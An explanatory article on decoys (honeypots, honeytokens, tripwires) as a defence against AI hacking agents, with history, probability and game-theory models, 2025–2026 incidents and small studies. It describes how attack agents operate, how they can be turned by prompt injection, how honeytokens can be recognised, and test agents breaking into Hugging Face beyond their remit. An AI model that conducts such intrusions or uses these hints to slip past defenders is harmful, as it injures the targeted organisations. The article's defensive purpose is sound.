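# Honeypots and booby-trapped code as a defence against AI agents that hack software

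## Decoys in computer security and the AI agents they now face

Defenders of computer systems have used decoys since the 1980s. They plant something that looks useful to an intruder but that no staff member needs, such as a password that opens nothing or a server with no customers, and set an alarm on it. Anyone who touches it has probably broken in. For most of that time, the intruders were people or simple programs. Since 2025, defenders have also faced AI agents, which are language models with hacking tools that can plan and carry out much of an intrusion by themselves. A decoy may detect such an agent reliably, or it may only slow the attack or make it more expensive, in which case the attack can still succeed. The evidence on this is recent, and much of it comes from small laboratory studies or from companies that sell decoys.

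### The kinds of trap

"Trap" is the general word for anything a defender plants to raise an alarm or hinder an intruder who touches it. A honeypot is a decoy server or service with no production use, so any visit to it is suspect. *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), describes the honeypot Cowrie as popular and open-source. Cowrie imitates the services administrators use to log in to a machine remotely.

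A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data that raises an alarm when somebody reads or uses it. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser suggests creating a fake access key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and saving it in a file named "credentials.legacy" beside the real credentials. A thief who copies the key and tries it on AWS sets off an alert. Many people call honeytokens canary tokens, and the security company Thinkst has a free service called Canarytokens that generates them.

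A tripwire is a check that raises an alarm when someone touches a marked file, host, address or string. Around 1990, the internet gateway of AT&T Bell Laboratories ran "finger", a service that gave out details about a machine's users, and mailed an alarm whenever a caller asked about certain users who did not exist. The gateway also had a booby trap, which is code or data that normal execution never reaches and that acts when an intruder triggers it. Old versions of the mail program sendmail had a DEBUG command that let outsiders run commands with full privileges. Vendors had long since closed the hole, but Cheswick explains in *An Evening with Berferd* that the gateway answered "OK" to the command anyway and mailed him the text that the caller had hoped to run.

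A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) confined the AI attack tool they tested in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* to internal networks whose only outside connection was to the tool's language model. A sandbox need not contain decoys, though a defender can put tripwires inside one.

### Why contact with a decoy is evidence

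These traps all rely on the premise that nobody with legitimate business needs the decoy, so contact with it is evidence of an intruder. The usual alternative is to search ordinary logs for suspicious behaviour. Bridges and colleagues explain that this is slow because the logs are so large and varied that a careful attacker can go unnoticed, and a single entry often lacks the information needed to distinguish an attack from routine activity.

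Bayes' rule shows how much the premise buys:

odds of an intruder after contact = odds before contact × (chance that an intruder touches the decoy ÷ chance that legitimate activity touches it)

In an invented example, an intruder is present on a given machine one day in 10,000. A conventional detector that catches 90% of intruders, but also goes off on 1% of days without an intruder, produces about 110 false alarms for every true one. A decoy that only half of intruders touch, and that innocent activity touches one day in a million, produces about 50 true alarms for every false one, even though it misses far more intruders than the detector.

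Nearly all of that strength comes from the fraction's small denominator, the chance that legitimate activity touches the decoy, so a backup program or search indexer that opens it weakens the evidence considerably. Cheswick ran into this problem early. His gateway received about a dozen finger requests a day, most of them legitimate, so he set the alarm to go off for queries about nonexistent users but not for general queries. A lack of contact is also much weaker evidence than contact. With the figures above, a day without contact only halves the odds that an intruder is present.

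### From Berkeley to honeywords

Clifford Stoll usually gets the credit for the first bait files. In August 1986 an intruder got into the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a Californian research institute with no classified work. The staff noticed when an accounting program could not balance its books because someone had added an account with no billing address. They let him continue while they printed his keystrokes and traced his connections. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) reports that over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. The trace reached a German city but went no further, because he never stayed connected long enough for technicians to find the individual telephone.

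So Stoll's group wrote fictitious memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and put them on an obscure laboratory computer. They set the permissions so that only the owner and the system manager could read the files, and they added alarms. The intruder found the memos and spent more than an hour reading them, during which the technicians completed the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States sent a letter asking for more documents, addressed to a secretary whom Stoll's group had invented for the files. The laboratory already knew it had an intruder, so the alarms added little. The memos helped mainly by keeping the intruder connected long enough for the technicians to finish the trace.

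Bill Cheswick set up a permanent ruse of this sort at Bell Labs. From July 1990 his gateway there offered fake services and a bogus password file whose passwords, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time". In January 1991 an intruder tried to get the password file with the DEBUG command, and Cheswick mailed him the bogus one. Within a week it was on a machine in France. When the intruder, whom Cheswick nicknamed Berferd, came back and tried to create an account for himself, Cheswick simulated the computer's responses by hand. He decided to pretend that the machine was badly run and very slow, so that his own delays and mistakes would look natural.

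Cheswick hoped to take up more of Berferd's time than he spent leading him on, but he concedes that Berferd won in the long run. At one point he shut the gateway down to keep up the pretence, but after half an hour he decided that the intruder was not worth delaying a night's mail. He then built a "jail", a walled-off part of a real machine where he could watch an intruder without improvising. Colleagues told him that a determined person could detect the jail and perhaps escape from it, but he reckoned that Berferd was always in too much of a hurry to notice.

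The Honeynet Project, which Lance Spitzner founded in 1999, organised volunteers to run whole networks of decoy machines and publish what they recorded. In *Honeywords*, Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest (2013) proposed putting decoys in the password file itself. Under their scheme, a system stores several passwords for each account, only one of them real, and a separate, better-protected server records which one. A thief who steals the file and cracks every entry still has to guess which password is real, and logging in with a decoy raises an alarm. With twenty passwords per account, the thief has a 95% chance of picking a decoy, but only if they cannot tell an invented password from one that a person chose.

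### How an attack agent works

An attack agent consists mainly of a language model and the software around it, called the harness. The model only takes in and produces text, so the harness opens connections and runs programs for it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a harness that gives the model a shell for running commands, a shared store for the agents' findings, and a planning component that splits the intrusion into separate jobs.

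Suppose the operator's goal is to find a way into a company's cloud storage. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, a description of the available tools, notes from earlier steps and the output of the last command. That output is a list of files, one of which is "credentials.legacy". The model replies with a command to print that file. The harness runs the command and adds the result, an access key, to the text for the next round. The model then proposes a command that queries AWS for the account the key belongs to, and the harness runs that too. If the key is a honeytoken, this query sets off the alarm. If the command fails, the harness includes the error message in the next text, and the model will probably propose something different.

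A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. Long intrusions produce more text than fits, so the harness has to drop or summarise older output and keep the important parts in its notes. The security company CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planning agents consumed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (words or pieces of words) during a single intrusion, iTnews reports. If each request had carried 50,000 tokens, that would make 28,000 requests, each repeating much of the text of the one before.

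Stoll's intruder needed more than an hour to read the false memos. A model could take in the same pages in seconds, so bait that was merely long would probably not have kept an agent connected. Agents also work in parallel. Microsoft says in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) that they can operate around the clock and try several ways in at the same time. @IT's *"Clearly Different from Humans"* (2026, in Japanese) describes a case from Google's investigations in which 27 events were logged in 23 seconds while ARTEX probed permissions in a victim's AWS account. In another case, errors in the log suggested that sub-agents working towards the same goal had overwritten each other's work.

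At this speed, an alarm helps stop an attack only if the response is quick. In one campaign that @IT describes, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. A honeytoken that fires in the fifth minute detects the intrusion but does not stop it if nobody reads the alert until the next morning.

An agent is also easy to restart. If it trips an alarm, its operator can start another copy, whereas a human intruder may lose his nerve or weeks of preparation. The new copy may still have access to information about the decoy from earlier runs. Roh and colleagues used one installation of ARTEX throughout their tests, and its database persisted from one task to the next. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records of other tasks.

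Perhaps the oddest difference between an AI agent and a human intruder is that the agent may act on instructions in the text it reads. A model receives its operator's goal and the contents of the files it reads in the same stream of text, so instructions in a file can change what it does next. Security people call this prompt injection and usually treat it as a weakness in useful agents. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that defenders can use it too, because attack agents take output that the defender controls "directly into their decision making loop". Thinkst sells decoys and has an interest in this conclusion, but the mechanism follows from the cycle described above.

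Fixed scanning scripts, like agents, run fast and in parallel, but they send the same list of probes whatever comes back. One campaign can involve both. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that part of an operation that used ARTEX swept through its victims in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a plain script with a target list. Elsewhere, @IT notes, ARTEX rewrote its scripts after errors and tried again. The contents of a decoy matter more against agents than against scripts, because an agent can read a false hint on a server and follow it to the next decoy, while a script may just record that the server exists and move on.

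Bridges and colleagues argue that agents are the right target for honeypots that use a language model to imitate a real system. In their view, scripted bots do not justify the expense and skilled humans see through the imitation. Their argument comes from a survey of the literature, in which they also criticise researchers for testing these systems mostly on unsophisticated traffic and small groups of people.

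### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign in which an AI agent did most of the hacking. It has since scored the campaign 100, the maximum, on its risk scale. Attackers use software around the model to chain the stages of an intrusion together, and Anthropic now expects this software to become a better guide to how dangerous they are than the techniques they ask the model for.

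In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no criminal behind the attack. The incident gave developers a reason to set traps for their own agents as well as other people's.

In the same month, a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Its six specialised agents turn the operator's goal into commands, using whichever outside language model the operator connects. By late August, Google's investigators were finding ARTEX in real intrusions. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) cites an FBI alert of 13 November that lists financial services, government, defence and healthcare among the targets.

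In October, Microsoft reported the largest publicly known case, in which a China-aligned group used ARTEX in a campaign that relied on credentials stolen from the IT company ConnectWise. The attackers tried to sign in to the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 organisations. Most of the attacks failed, but some gained privileged access in under three hours. Autumn-27 withdrew the code that month because of the abuse, but copies were already circulating. By late November, Microsoft had seen both state-backed and criminal groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

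Humans are still involved in these attacks. In one ARTEX campaign against more than 200 organisations, a human operator kept issuing instructions in Mandarin, and a Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. In mid-November, Google reported the first case of attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities with no human involved. Those are only some of the stages of an intrusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in three to six months.

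These tools are noisy for now, which helps defenders who plant decoys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote on 24 November that they "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that ARTEX agents sent requests to the company's worldwide network of decoy sensors between 3 October and 5 November, and that some of those requests contained the agents' working memory from live campaigns. The agency also warned that future frameworks may be built for stealth.

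## Deciding what a trap must do: detection, delay or deterrence

A defender may plant a trap to detect intruders, delay them, or deter them by making the attack look not worth trying. A trap that does one of these well can fail at the others. A fake access key with an alarm on it may detect an intrusion without slowing it. A maze of fake web pages may hold an agent for an hour, but if nobody is monitoring the maze, the agent can then carry on with its attack.

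### The chance that an intruder touches a trap

Suppose a defender plants k traps and an intruder touches each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The intruder misses one trap with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical example, if an intruder has an independent 30% chance of touching each trap, the chance of touching at least one is 83% with five traps (1 − 0.7^5) and 97% with ten. This is a good reason to scatter several simple traps instead of perfecting one.

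The 83% figure assumes that an agent's chance of touching each trap is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all five traps are fake AWS keys from the same generator, and half of all attack agents recognise that generator's keys. Those agents avoid all five. The other half still touch at least one 83% of the time, so the overall chance falls to 42%. Doubling the number of keys raises it only to 49%, and adding more can never raise it above 50%. Adding five traps of a different kind instead raises the chance to 66%, even if half of agents recognise those too, provided that recognising one kind is independent of recognising the other.

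Traps can also fail together because of where they are placed. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set an agent running on a small local model to steal records from a mock web service. The service had a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key. The decoys beside it included a backup file with a fake key and, in one version, a fake interface that kept offering more pages to read. In both versions the agent found the real key, used it and had the records after six requests, in about a minute, without requesting any decoys. Ghifiardi ran each version only once, so the result shows that decoys can fail this way, but not how often they do. An agent that already has what it needs has little reason to look further, and more decoys in the same places would not have changed that.

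### How often an alarm is right

People also have to believe the alarm. If a is the share of sessions that are attacks, t the share of attacks that touch the trap and f the share of innocent sessions that touch it, then Bayes' rule, written as a probability instead of odds, gives

chance that an alert is right = a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack and the trap catches 90% of attackers. If 0.1% of innocent sessions also trigger it, 10,000 sessions produce about ten false alerts and 0.9 true ones, so only about 8% of alerts come from attackers. If 0.001% of innocent sessions trigger it, that share rises to about 90%, even though the trap catches the same number of attackers.

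Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detectors in general. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users and a million log records a day. If two intrusions a day each affected ten records, 2 records in 100,000 would be part of an attack. Even a detector that caught all of them would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and he expected people to ignore them. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach the lower rate while still catching most attacks. Decoys have a better chance of reaching it, because the defender does not have to describe in advance what an attack looks like.

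Adding traps also adds false alerts, since each trap is another thing an innocent user can stumble on. Suppose 0.001% of innocent sessions touch each of the five traps in the earlier example. Going from one trap to five raises the chance of detection from 30% to 83%, but lowers the share of alerts that are correct from 75% to 62%. A defender could wait for contact with two different traps before acting, which would still catch 47% of attackers. This removes nearly all the false alerts if innocent contacts are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a backup program that opens one decoy file will probably open the rest.

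AI agents that work for legitimate users may cause more false alerts than backup programs do. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead of its own, and was locked out. This was a single run with a small model. If such agents accounted for one innocent session in 200 and 2% of them took the bait, they alone would trigger the trap in 0.01% of innocent sessions, and slightly less than half of alerts would be correct.

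### Delay and the time to respond

A correct alert may still come too late. To stop an attack, a trap has to satisfy

time to contact + time to respond < time to the attacker's goal

Winn Schwartau calls the general idea time-based security and writes it as P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and response together. In his example, a jeweller's window gives no protection and the alarm and police together take 121 seconds, so the robbers plan to be gone in two minutes. A decoy can help on either side of the inequality, by triggering the alarm sooner (reducing D) or by wasting the intruder's time (increasing P).

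CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average "breakout time" of criminal intruders in 2025, meaning the time from first access until the intruder moves on to other machines, at 29 minutes. If an intruder touches a honeytoken after ten minutes, and a human analyst needs another 15 to read the alert and disable the stolen account, the analyst cuts off the intruder after 25 minutes, four minutes before the average breakout.

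The same analyst would be too slow to stop a faster attack. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who broke into an AWS environment in November 2025 and had administrator rights eight minutes later. Even if that intruder had touched a honeytoken in the second minute, the analyst would have finished in the 17th, nine minutes too late. A decoy would have had to delay the intruder by more than nine minutes for the analyst to finish first.

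The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes another case in which the intruder began copying data out within four minutes. Defenders also have less time to respond when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another. The median delay before that handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). All these figures come from companies that sell security services, and they measure different stages of an attack.

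An automatic response can be fast enough to stop an intruder. Ghifiardi connected a real honeypot program, OpenCanary, to a gateway that cut off any client that tried to log in to the decoy. The attacker's client held a valid key, but the gateway refused its next request for the records no more than 303 milliseconds after the decoy login began. If the intruder that took eight minutes had touched such a decoy in the second minute, the response would have come with about six minutes left.

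With a response that fast, nearly all the remaining delay is time to contact. When Ghifiardi set groups of agents on the service, the gateway cut off three of them as soon as they used a fake key. They had received the key 39, 54 and 59 seconds earlier, so a faster response would not have caught them sooner.

Automatic responses also make false alarms more harmful. If only 8% of alerts are right, about eleven of every twelve lockouts hit an innocent client. Ghifiardi limited the damage by blocking only the client that had touched the decoy, and only for 15 minutes. A legitimate client running alongside it completed all 100 of its requests. But such a narrow block doesn't stop the attacker's other agents, which kept their access in the group tests. Since an operator can replace a lost agent cheaply, the defender must then cancel any real credentials the agent has used and close the way it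 got in.

Wasting one agent's time may not delay the whole attack. If six agents search a network in parallel and one gets stuck in an endless set of fake pages, the attack takes only as long as the other five need. The trap does delay the attack if it stands on the only route to the goal, or if all the agents draw on one limited budget. A limited budget can also make a trap look more effective than it is. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, six agents shared a single local model and ran out of time after three minutes, having managed about five turns each. They stole nothing, but the traps had not stopped any of them.

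### Deterrence and the share of decoys

Deterrence has to work before any alarm goes off, by convincing the operator that the attack will not pay. Suppose a share h of the targets are decoys and the attacker cannot tell which. A real target brings the attacker a gain V, and a decoy costs a loss L. Attacking a target at random then brings, on average,

(1 − h) × V − h × L

This is positive when h is below V ÷ (V + L), so to make it negative the defender needs more than V ÷ L decoys for every real target.

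Published game models of honeypots give the same threshold. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) uses a signalling game, in which one player has private information and chooses what to show the other. The defender can disguise honeypots as normal machines or normal machines as honeypots, and the attacker then decides what to attack. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) adapts this game with a gain of 15 and a loss of 22, which puts the threshold at 15 ÷ 37, or about 41%. In this version, the attacker learns nothing from a machine's appearance because the defender always has a reason to mislead. The attacker therefore considers only the share of machines that are honeypots, and attacks only if that share is below the threshold.

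When the share of honeypots rises from 40% to 41%, the attacker goes from attacking every machine to attacking none. But the deterrent is fragile near that point, because the attacker expects almost the same result whether or not they attack. Pawlick and Zhu warn that someone willing to bear a small loss in order to do harm would attack regardless.

Deterrence weakens further if the attacker can sometimes recognise a honeypot. Pawlick and Zhu gave their attacker a test that flags 80% of disguised machines but also, wrongly, half of the undisguised ones. When half the network is honeypots, this test is enough to make an attacker attack who would otherwise stay away. If the defender presents every machine as normal, a real machine passes the test half the time and a honeypot a fifth of the time, so a machine that passes is more likely than average to be real. With the same gain and loss, honeypots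 must then make up about 63% of the network to deter the attacker.

The test can also help the defender. When honeypots make up about 30% to 40% of the network, an attacker with the test leaves some machines alone, but would attack all of them without it.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, changed two of the assumptions. In their model, real machines cannot change their behaviour to suit the defender, so a fixed share of them, γ, look busy and the rest look quiet. Running a honeypot also costs money. Their threshold has the form γV ÷ (γV + L), where V and L are the gain and loss on busy-looking machines, and it reduces to the simple rule when every real machine looks busy. If only half do, the gain of 15 and loss of 22 give a threshold of about 25%, because the honeypots can concentrate among the busy-looking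 machines, which the attacker most wants to reach. Just above this threshold, the attacker still attacks every quiet-looking machine and some of the busy-looking ones.

Attackers value some targets more than others, so a defender can also make decoys resemble the valuable ones. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes games by Píbil, Kiekintveld and their colleagues in which the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot appears. Suppose a company has 100 machines, four of them databases. If it added six decoy databases, they would make up less than 6% of the network but 60% of its apparent databases. That 60% exceeds Pawlick and Zhu's threshold for an attacker who wants only databases.

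All of this depends on L, which is small for an agent that its operator can restart. If one copy is caught, the operator may lose only some tokens and a stolen account. If the gain stays at 15 and the loss drops from 22 to 1, the threshold rises to 94%, or 15 decoys for every real machine. At a loss of 0.1, the defender would need 150 decoys for every real machine.

L can be higher than that. The agents that sent their working memory to Amazon's decoy sensors exposed live campaigns, and an operator who fears such exposure has more to lose than tokens. But the models also assume that the attacker knows the share of decoys and calculates whether an attack is worthwhile, whereas current agents touch nearly everything they find. To deter their operators, a defender would have to advertise the decoys, which would give the operators a reason to build agents that look for them.

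### Conditions for reliable detection

Detection asks less of the attacker than deterrence does, since the intruder need not know about the trap or fear it. It asks rather more of the defender:

- The trap has to stand on the attacker's path. When Ghifiardi removed the leaked key from the debugging page and put a fake one in its place, the agent used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions.
- It has to be hard to tell from the real thing. An AWS key with a generic user name may be valid in form and still look wrong for the company that supposedly owns it. *PHANTOM* (2026) presents a generator that fits honeytokens to the organisation, and reports that three scanner models would flag 13% of its tokens, against 39.1% of tokens made from templates. Those are the developers' own figures.
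- Legitimate clients must have no use for it, and that now includes AI assistants, which may pick up a key merely because it looks useful.
- The alarm must be out of the attacker's reach. An intruder who can silence it goes unseen, and one who can forge it can get legitimate clients locked out. Ghifiardi's gateway accepted alerts only with a valid signature, and it refused copies of old ones.
- The response has to arrive in time. The defender can check this by touching the trap and measuring how long it takes until the access stops.

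A trap may still be worth having if it is off the path that some intruders take, since it catches others. It may also be worth having if the response is late, since the defender at least learns of the break-in.

### The objection from upkeep

Decoys have been available for about forty years but have never become standard practice. One likely reason is that defenders must patch and monitor each honeypot and keep it similar to the real machines as those change. In ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy*, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig says that decoys work only for organisations ready to watch them and respond, so they suit those with mature security programmes. Hardening may also be a better use of the same time. In Ghifiardi's main comparison, removing the leaked key stopped every theft by itself, and putting bait in its place added detection but no further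 prevention.

There is also little evidence that the effort is worthwhile. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran trials with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of decoys. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics* reports that most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, but that measures of what the decoys had achieved were lacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* adds that suppliers' inconsistent terminology makes the market hard for buyers to understand.

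The reply is that upkeep differs enormously between kinds of trap. A rough test of whether one is worth it compares its yearly cost with

chance of an intrusion × chance that the trap stops it in time × loss avoided

Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious intrusion each year, its traps would stop 40% of intrusions in time, and each one stopped saves $500,000. The traps are then worth $10,000 a year. A handful of honeytokens that take two days of staff time a year would easily pay for themselves. A network of honeypots that occupies an engineer for six months would not, unless intrusions were much more likely or more damaging. Nobody can yet estimate the 40% figure with confidence, but the honeytokens would pay for themselves even if it were much lower.

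## Planting decoy credentials and files

Honeytokens take little work to maintain because the defender has no decoy machine to patch. The defender plants a piece of data, and a log or server elsewhere records when somebody uses it. AWS keeps that record for a fake AWS key.

### How a fake cloud key raises an alarm

An AWS access key consists of an ID, which goes out with every request, and a secret, which the user's software uses to sign the request. AWS looks up the ID, checks the signature, and then checks whether the key's owner may do what the request asks. If a defender made up a random ID, AWS would find no owner and reject the request, and the defender would never hear about it. A working decoy therefore has to be a genuine key that can do nothing:

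1. The defender, or a service such as Canarytokens, creates a user in an AWS account and gives that user no permissions.
2. AWS issues a key for the user, and the defender saves it where an intruder is likely to look.
3. An intruder finds the key and tries it. A common first request asks which account the key belongs to. AWS answers that even for a user without permissions, so the key appears to work.
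4. AWS records the request in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. It also records most requests that it refuses.
5. A program that watches the log finds the key's ID there and sends the defender an alert.

A decoy key in a file sets off the alarm only when the intruder tries to use it. If they copy the file and wait a week before trying the key, the alarm goes off a week after the theft. A defender can get an earlier warning by putting the decoy in a place that logs every read. For example, AWS records each request to read a secret in Secrets Manager, its service for storing passwords and keys. Laptops and shared drives often keep no such log, so the defender has to rely on the intruder trying the key. The security company Tracebit sells decoy files of this kind for laptops, file shares and business applications such as Salesforce.

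The last step can be slow. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser warns that alerts for Canarytokens' AWS keys can arrive 2 to 30 minutes after the intruder's request. With a 30-minute delay, the intruder who took eight minutes to get administrator rights would have finished long before the alert arrived.

### Hostnames, web addresses and documents

Other honeytokens get the intruder's software to contact a server that the defender or the token service controls. A DNS honeytoken is a unique hostname. DNS translates hostnames into network addresses, and the token service runs the server that answers lookups for this one. If a configuration file lists the hostname as the address of a database, an agent that tries to connect must look up the name first, and the lookup sets off the alarm even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

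A web-address honeytoken is a link to a page that nobody needs, such as a fake admin dashboard listed in a project's documentation. The server raises an alert when it receives a request for the page. Zeltser considers these the honeytokens most prone to false alarms, because people click on links, and automatic build systems and document indexers fetch any address they find.

A decoy copy of a database sets off an alarm when somebody imports it. A honeytoken in a Word or PDF file refers to something at a unique address, and the alarm goes off when the program that opens the file fetches it. But an agent often reads a Word file by running a script that extracts the text, and such a script would not fetch anything, so a document that reliably catches a person who double-clicks on it may miss an agent. A fake key or hostname in the text avoids this problem if the agent tries to use it.

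Some decoys suit agents in particular. AI coding assistants keep a file listing the tool servers they can connect to through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds an entry called "vault" to this file. The entry points to a small program that imitates a tool server and offers one tool for reading secrets and another for querying a production database. An intruder who asks for the list of tools is exploring. Calling a tool reveals more, because the intruder has to specify which secret or data they want. The secrets tool returns a fake AWS key. If that key is also a honeytoken, trying it triggers a second alert.

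### What an alert reveals

A typical alert gives the time, the IP address the request came from, the approximate location of that address, and the name the client software gave for itself. An alert from an AWS key can also show what the thief tried to do with the key.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes an example from a group of decoy servers that he runs with Glenn Thorpe. They had put fake AWS keys in files named ".env", where programs often keep their settings. Over six days in August and September, somebody using six machines rented from Google's cloud stole 53 of the keys. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried the keys on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and asked for the cheapest model available. The decoy servers recorded who took the keys and the alerts showed what the thief wanted them for, which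 was AI computing at someone else's expense. This thief ran a fixed script, and nothing suggests that an AI agent was involved.

The same case shows that some of the details are of little use. On each run, the script gave between 43 and 473 false names for its software, including those of crawlers belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the last theft, the request to Bedrock came from a machine that had never touched the decoy servers, so blocking the address that took the key would not have stopped the request. A DNS alert is even less specific, because the lookup usually comes from the intruder's internet provider or another intermediary.

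The most useful information from an alert may be where the decoy key was planted. If a defender puts a different key on each machine, an alert shows which machine the intruder reached. Tracebit applies this to GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. Every run gets its own decoy key, so an alert identifies the project, the job and the exact run that leaked the key.

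### What gives a honeytoken away

An intruder may recognise a honeytoken without triggering its alert. Researchers have catalogued features that identify Canarytokens hosted by Thinkst, and Zeltser recommends that defenders who expect sophisticated attackers run the Canarytokens software on their own systems. An AWS key's ID encodes the number of the account that issued it, and anyone can decode that number offline. If thousands of decoy keys come from a few accounts whose numbers are known, a script can check a stolen key against those numbers and discard it without using it.

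A decoy can also stand out because it does not fit its environment. Tracebit gives the example of a resource that nobody has accessed for six months, and warns that AI can quickly go through enough data to notice such decoys. Suspicion alone can change what a model does. In *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, Cox (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash which of several cloud resources to attack, and the model reversed its choice when he added that there might be a honeypot. Cox, who is a founder of Tracebit, tested only a single prompt and did not run an attack.

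Fitting the decoy to the organisation should help, but the evidence in *PHANTOM* is weaker than it looks. Its generator scored about the same as simple templates on valid format, and much better on fit with the organisation (0.705 against 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1). The reported rise in human acceptance from 6% to 100% was calculated with a formula, without human participants. The formula gives higher scores for company-specific terms, which the generator inserts by design. The generator's AWS keys are random strings, one character longer than real ones, so using them would not raise an alarm. A defender can still apply the idea by placing a real key with no permissions among service names and addresses that the company uses.

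### A decoy beside the leak and a decoy in its place

Even a perfectly realistic decoy is useless if the intruder never looks at it. In Ghifiardi's first test, described earlier, an agent took a real key from a leaking debugging page and never touched a decoy. The service would have ended the session if the agent had used the fake key or touched decoys 12 times. In a session without decoys, the same agent found the real key but failed to get the records, because it kept requesting them at the wrong address until its three minutes ran out. One session in each setting is too few to tell whether the decoys had any effect on theft.

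Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 in each of three versions of the service:

- In the first version, the debugging page leaked the real key. The agent stole the records in 20 of 20 sessions.
- In the second, Ghifiardi had hardened the service by removing the page. The agent stole the records in 0 of 20 sessions.
- In the third, the page returned a fake key, and a gateway in front of the service cut off anyone who used it. The agent again stole the records in 0 of 20 sessions, and the gateway cut it off in 19 of them.

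He matched the sessions in sets of three that shared a task and a random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent succeeded against the leaking version and failed against the version with the decoy. If the change had made no difference, each set would have been equally likely to go the other way, so the chance of all 20 going in one direction is 2 × (1/2)^20, or about 2 in a million. The second and third versions had the same outcome in every set, so the hardening prevented the thefts and the decoy only detected the agent.

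The comparison could not show whether fake keys prevent further thefts, though, because hardening had already cut thefts to zero and the service had only one weakness. A real network usually has other weaknesses that the defender does not know about, and cutting off an intruder at the first fake key might stop them from finding the next real one. Ghifiardi also did not test a fake key on the agent's path while the real leak remained open. The results therefore support removing a leak and putting bait in its place, but they don't show that bait can protect a leak that is still there.

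In the one session where the gateway did not cut the agent off, the agent read the page with the fake key but then tried a different, invalid key. It spent its remaining turns requesting a page that did not exist. An alarm triggered by reading the page would have caught this agent too, but it would also raise more false alerts.

Ghifiardi acknowledges the study's limits. Both models were small enough to run on a single computer, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), far smaller than the models that real attackers can rent. The study used one artificial target with one planted weakness. In the 60 sessions, the instructions told the agent which pages to examine and where the records were, so the study measured whether it could exploit a known weakness, not whether it could find one. Even for this model and task, 0 thefts in 20 sessions is compatible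 with a true success rate of up to 16%.

### Tracebit's tests in AWS

In Tracebit's own tests, AI agents touched decoys at a much higher rate when the decoys were placed among real resources. Tracebit has a strong interest in this result, because it sells such decoys, which it calls canaries, and has described AI attackers as an "existential threat" to a company like itself.

In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published in November 2026, the company describes running a modified copy of ARTEX 59 times in a replica of a corporate AWS environment. The agents began with limited permissions and could exploit weaknesses to reach protected data or gain more rights. They touched at least one decoy in every run. The time this took depended on the model:

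| Model running in ARTEX | Runs | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 | 1 min 31 s | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 1 min 46 s | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 2 min 43 s | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 min 54 s | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 4 min 6 s | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12 min 36 s | 0 |

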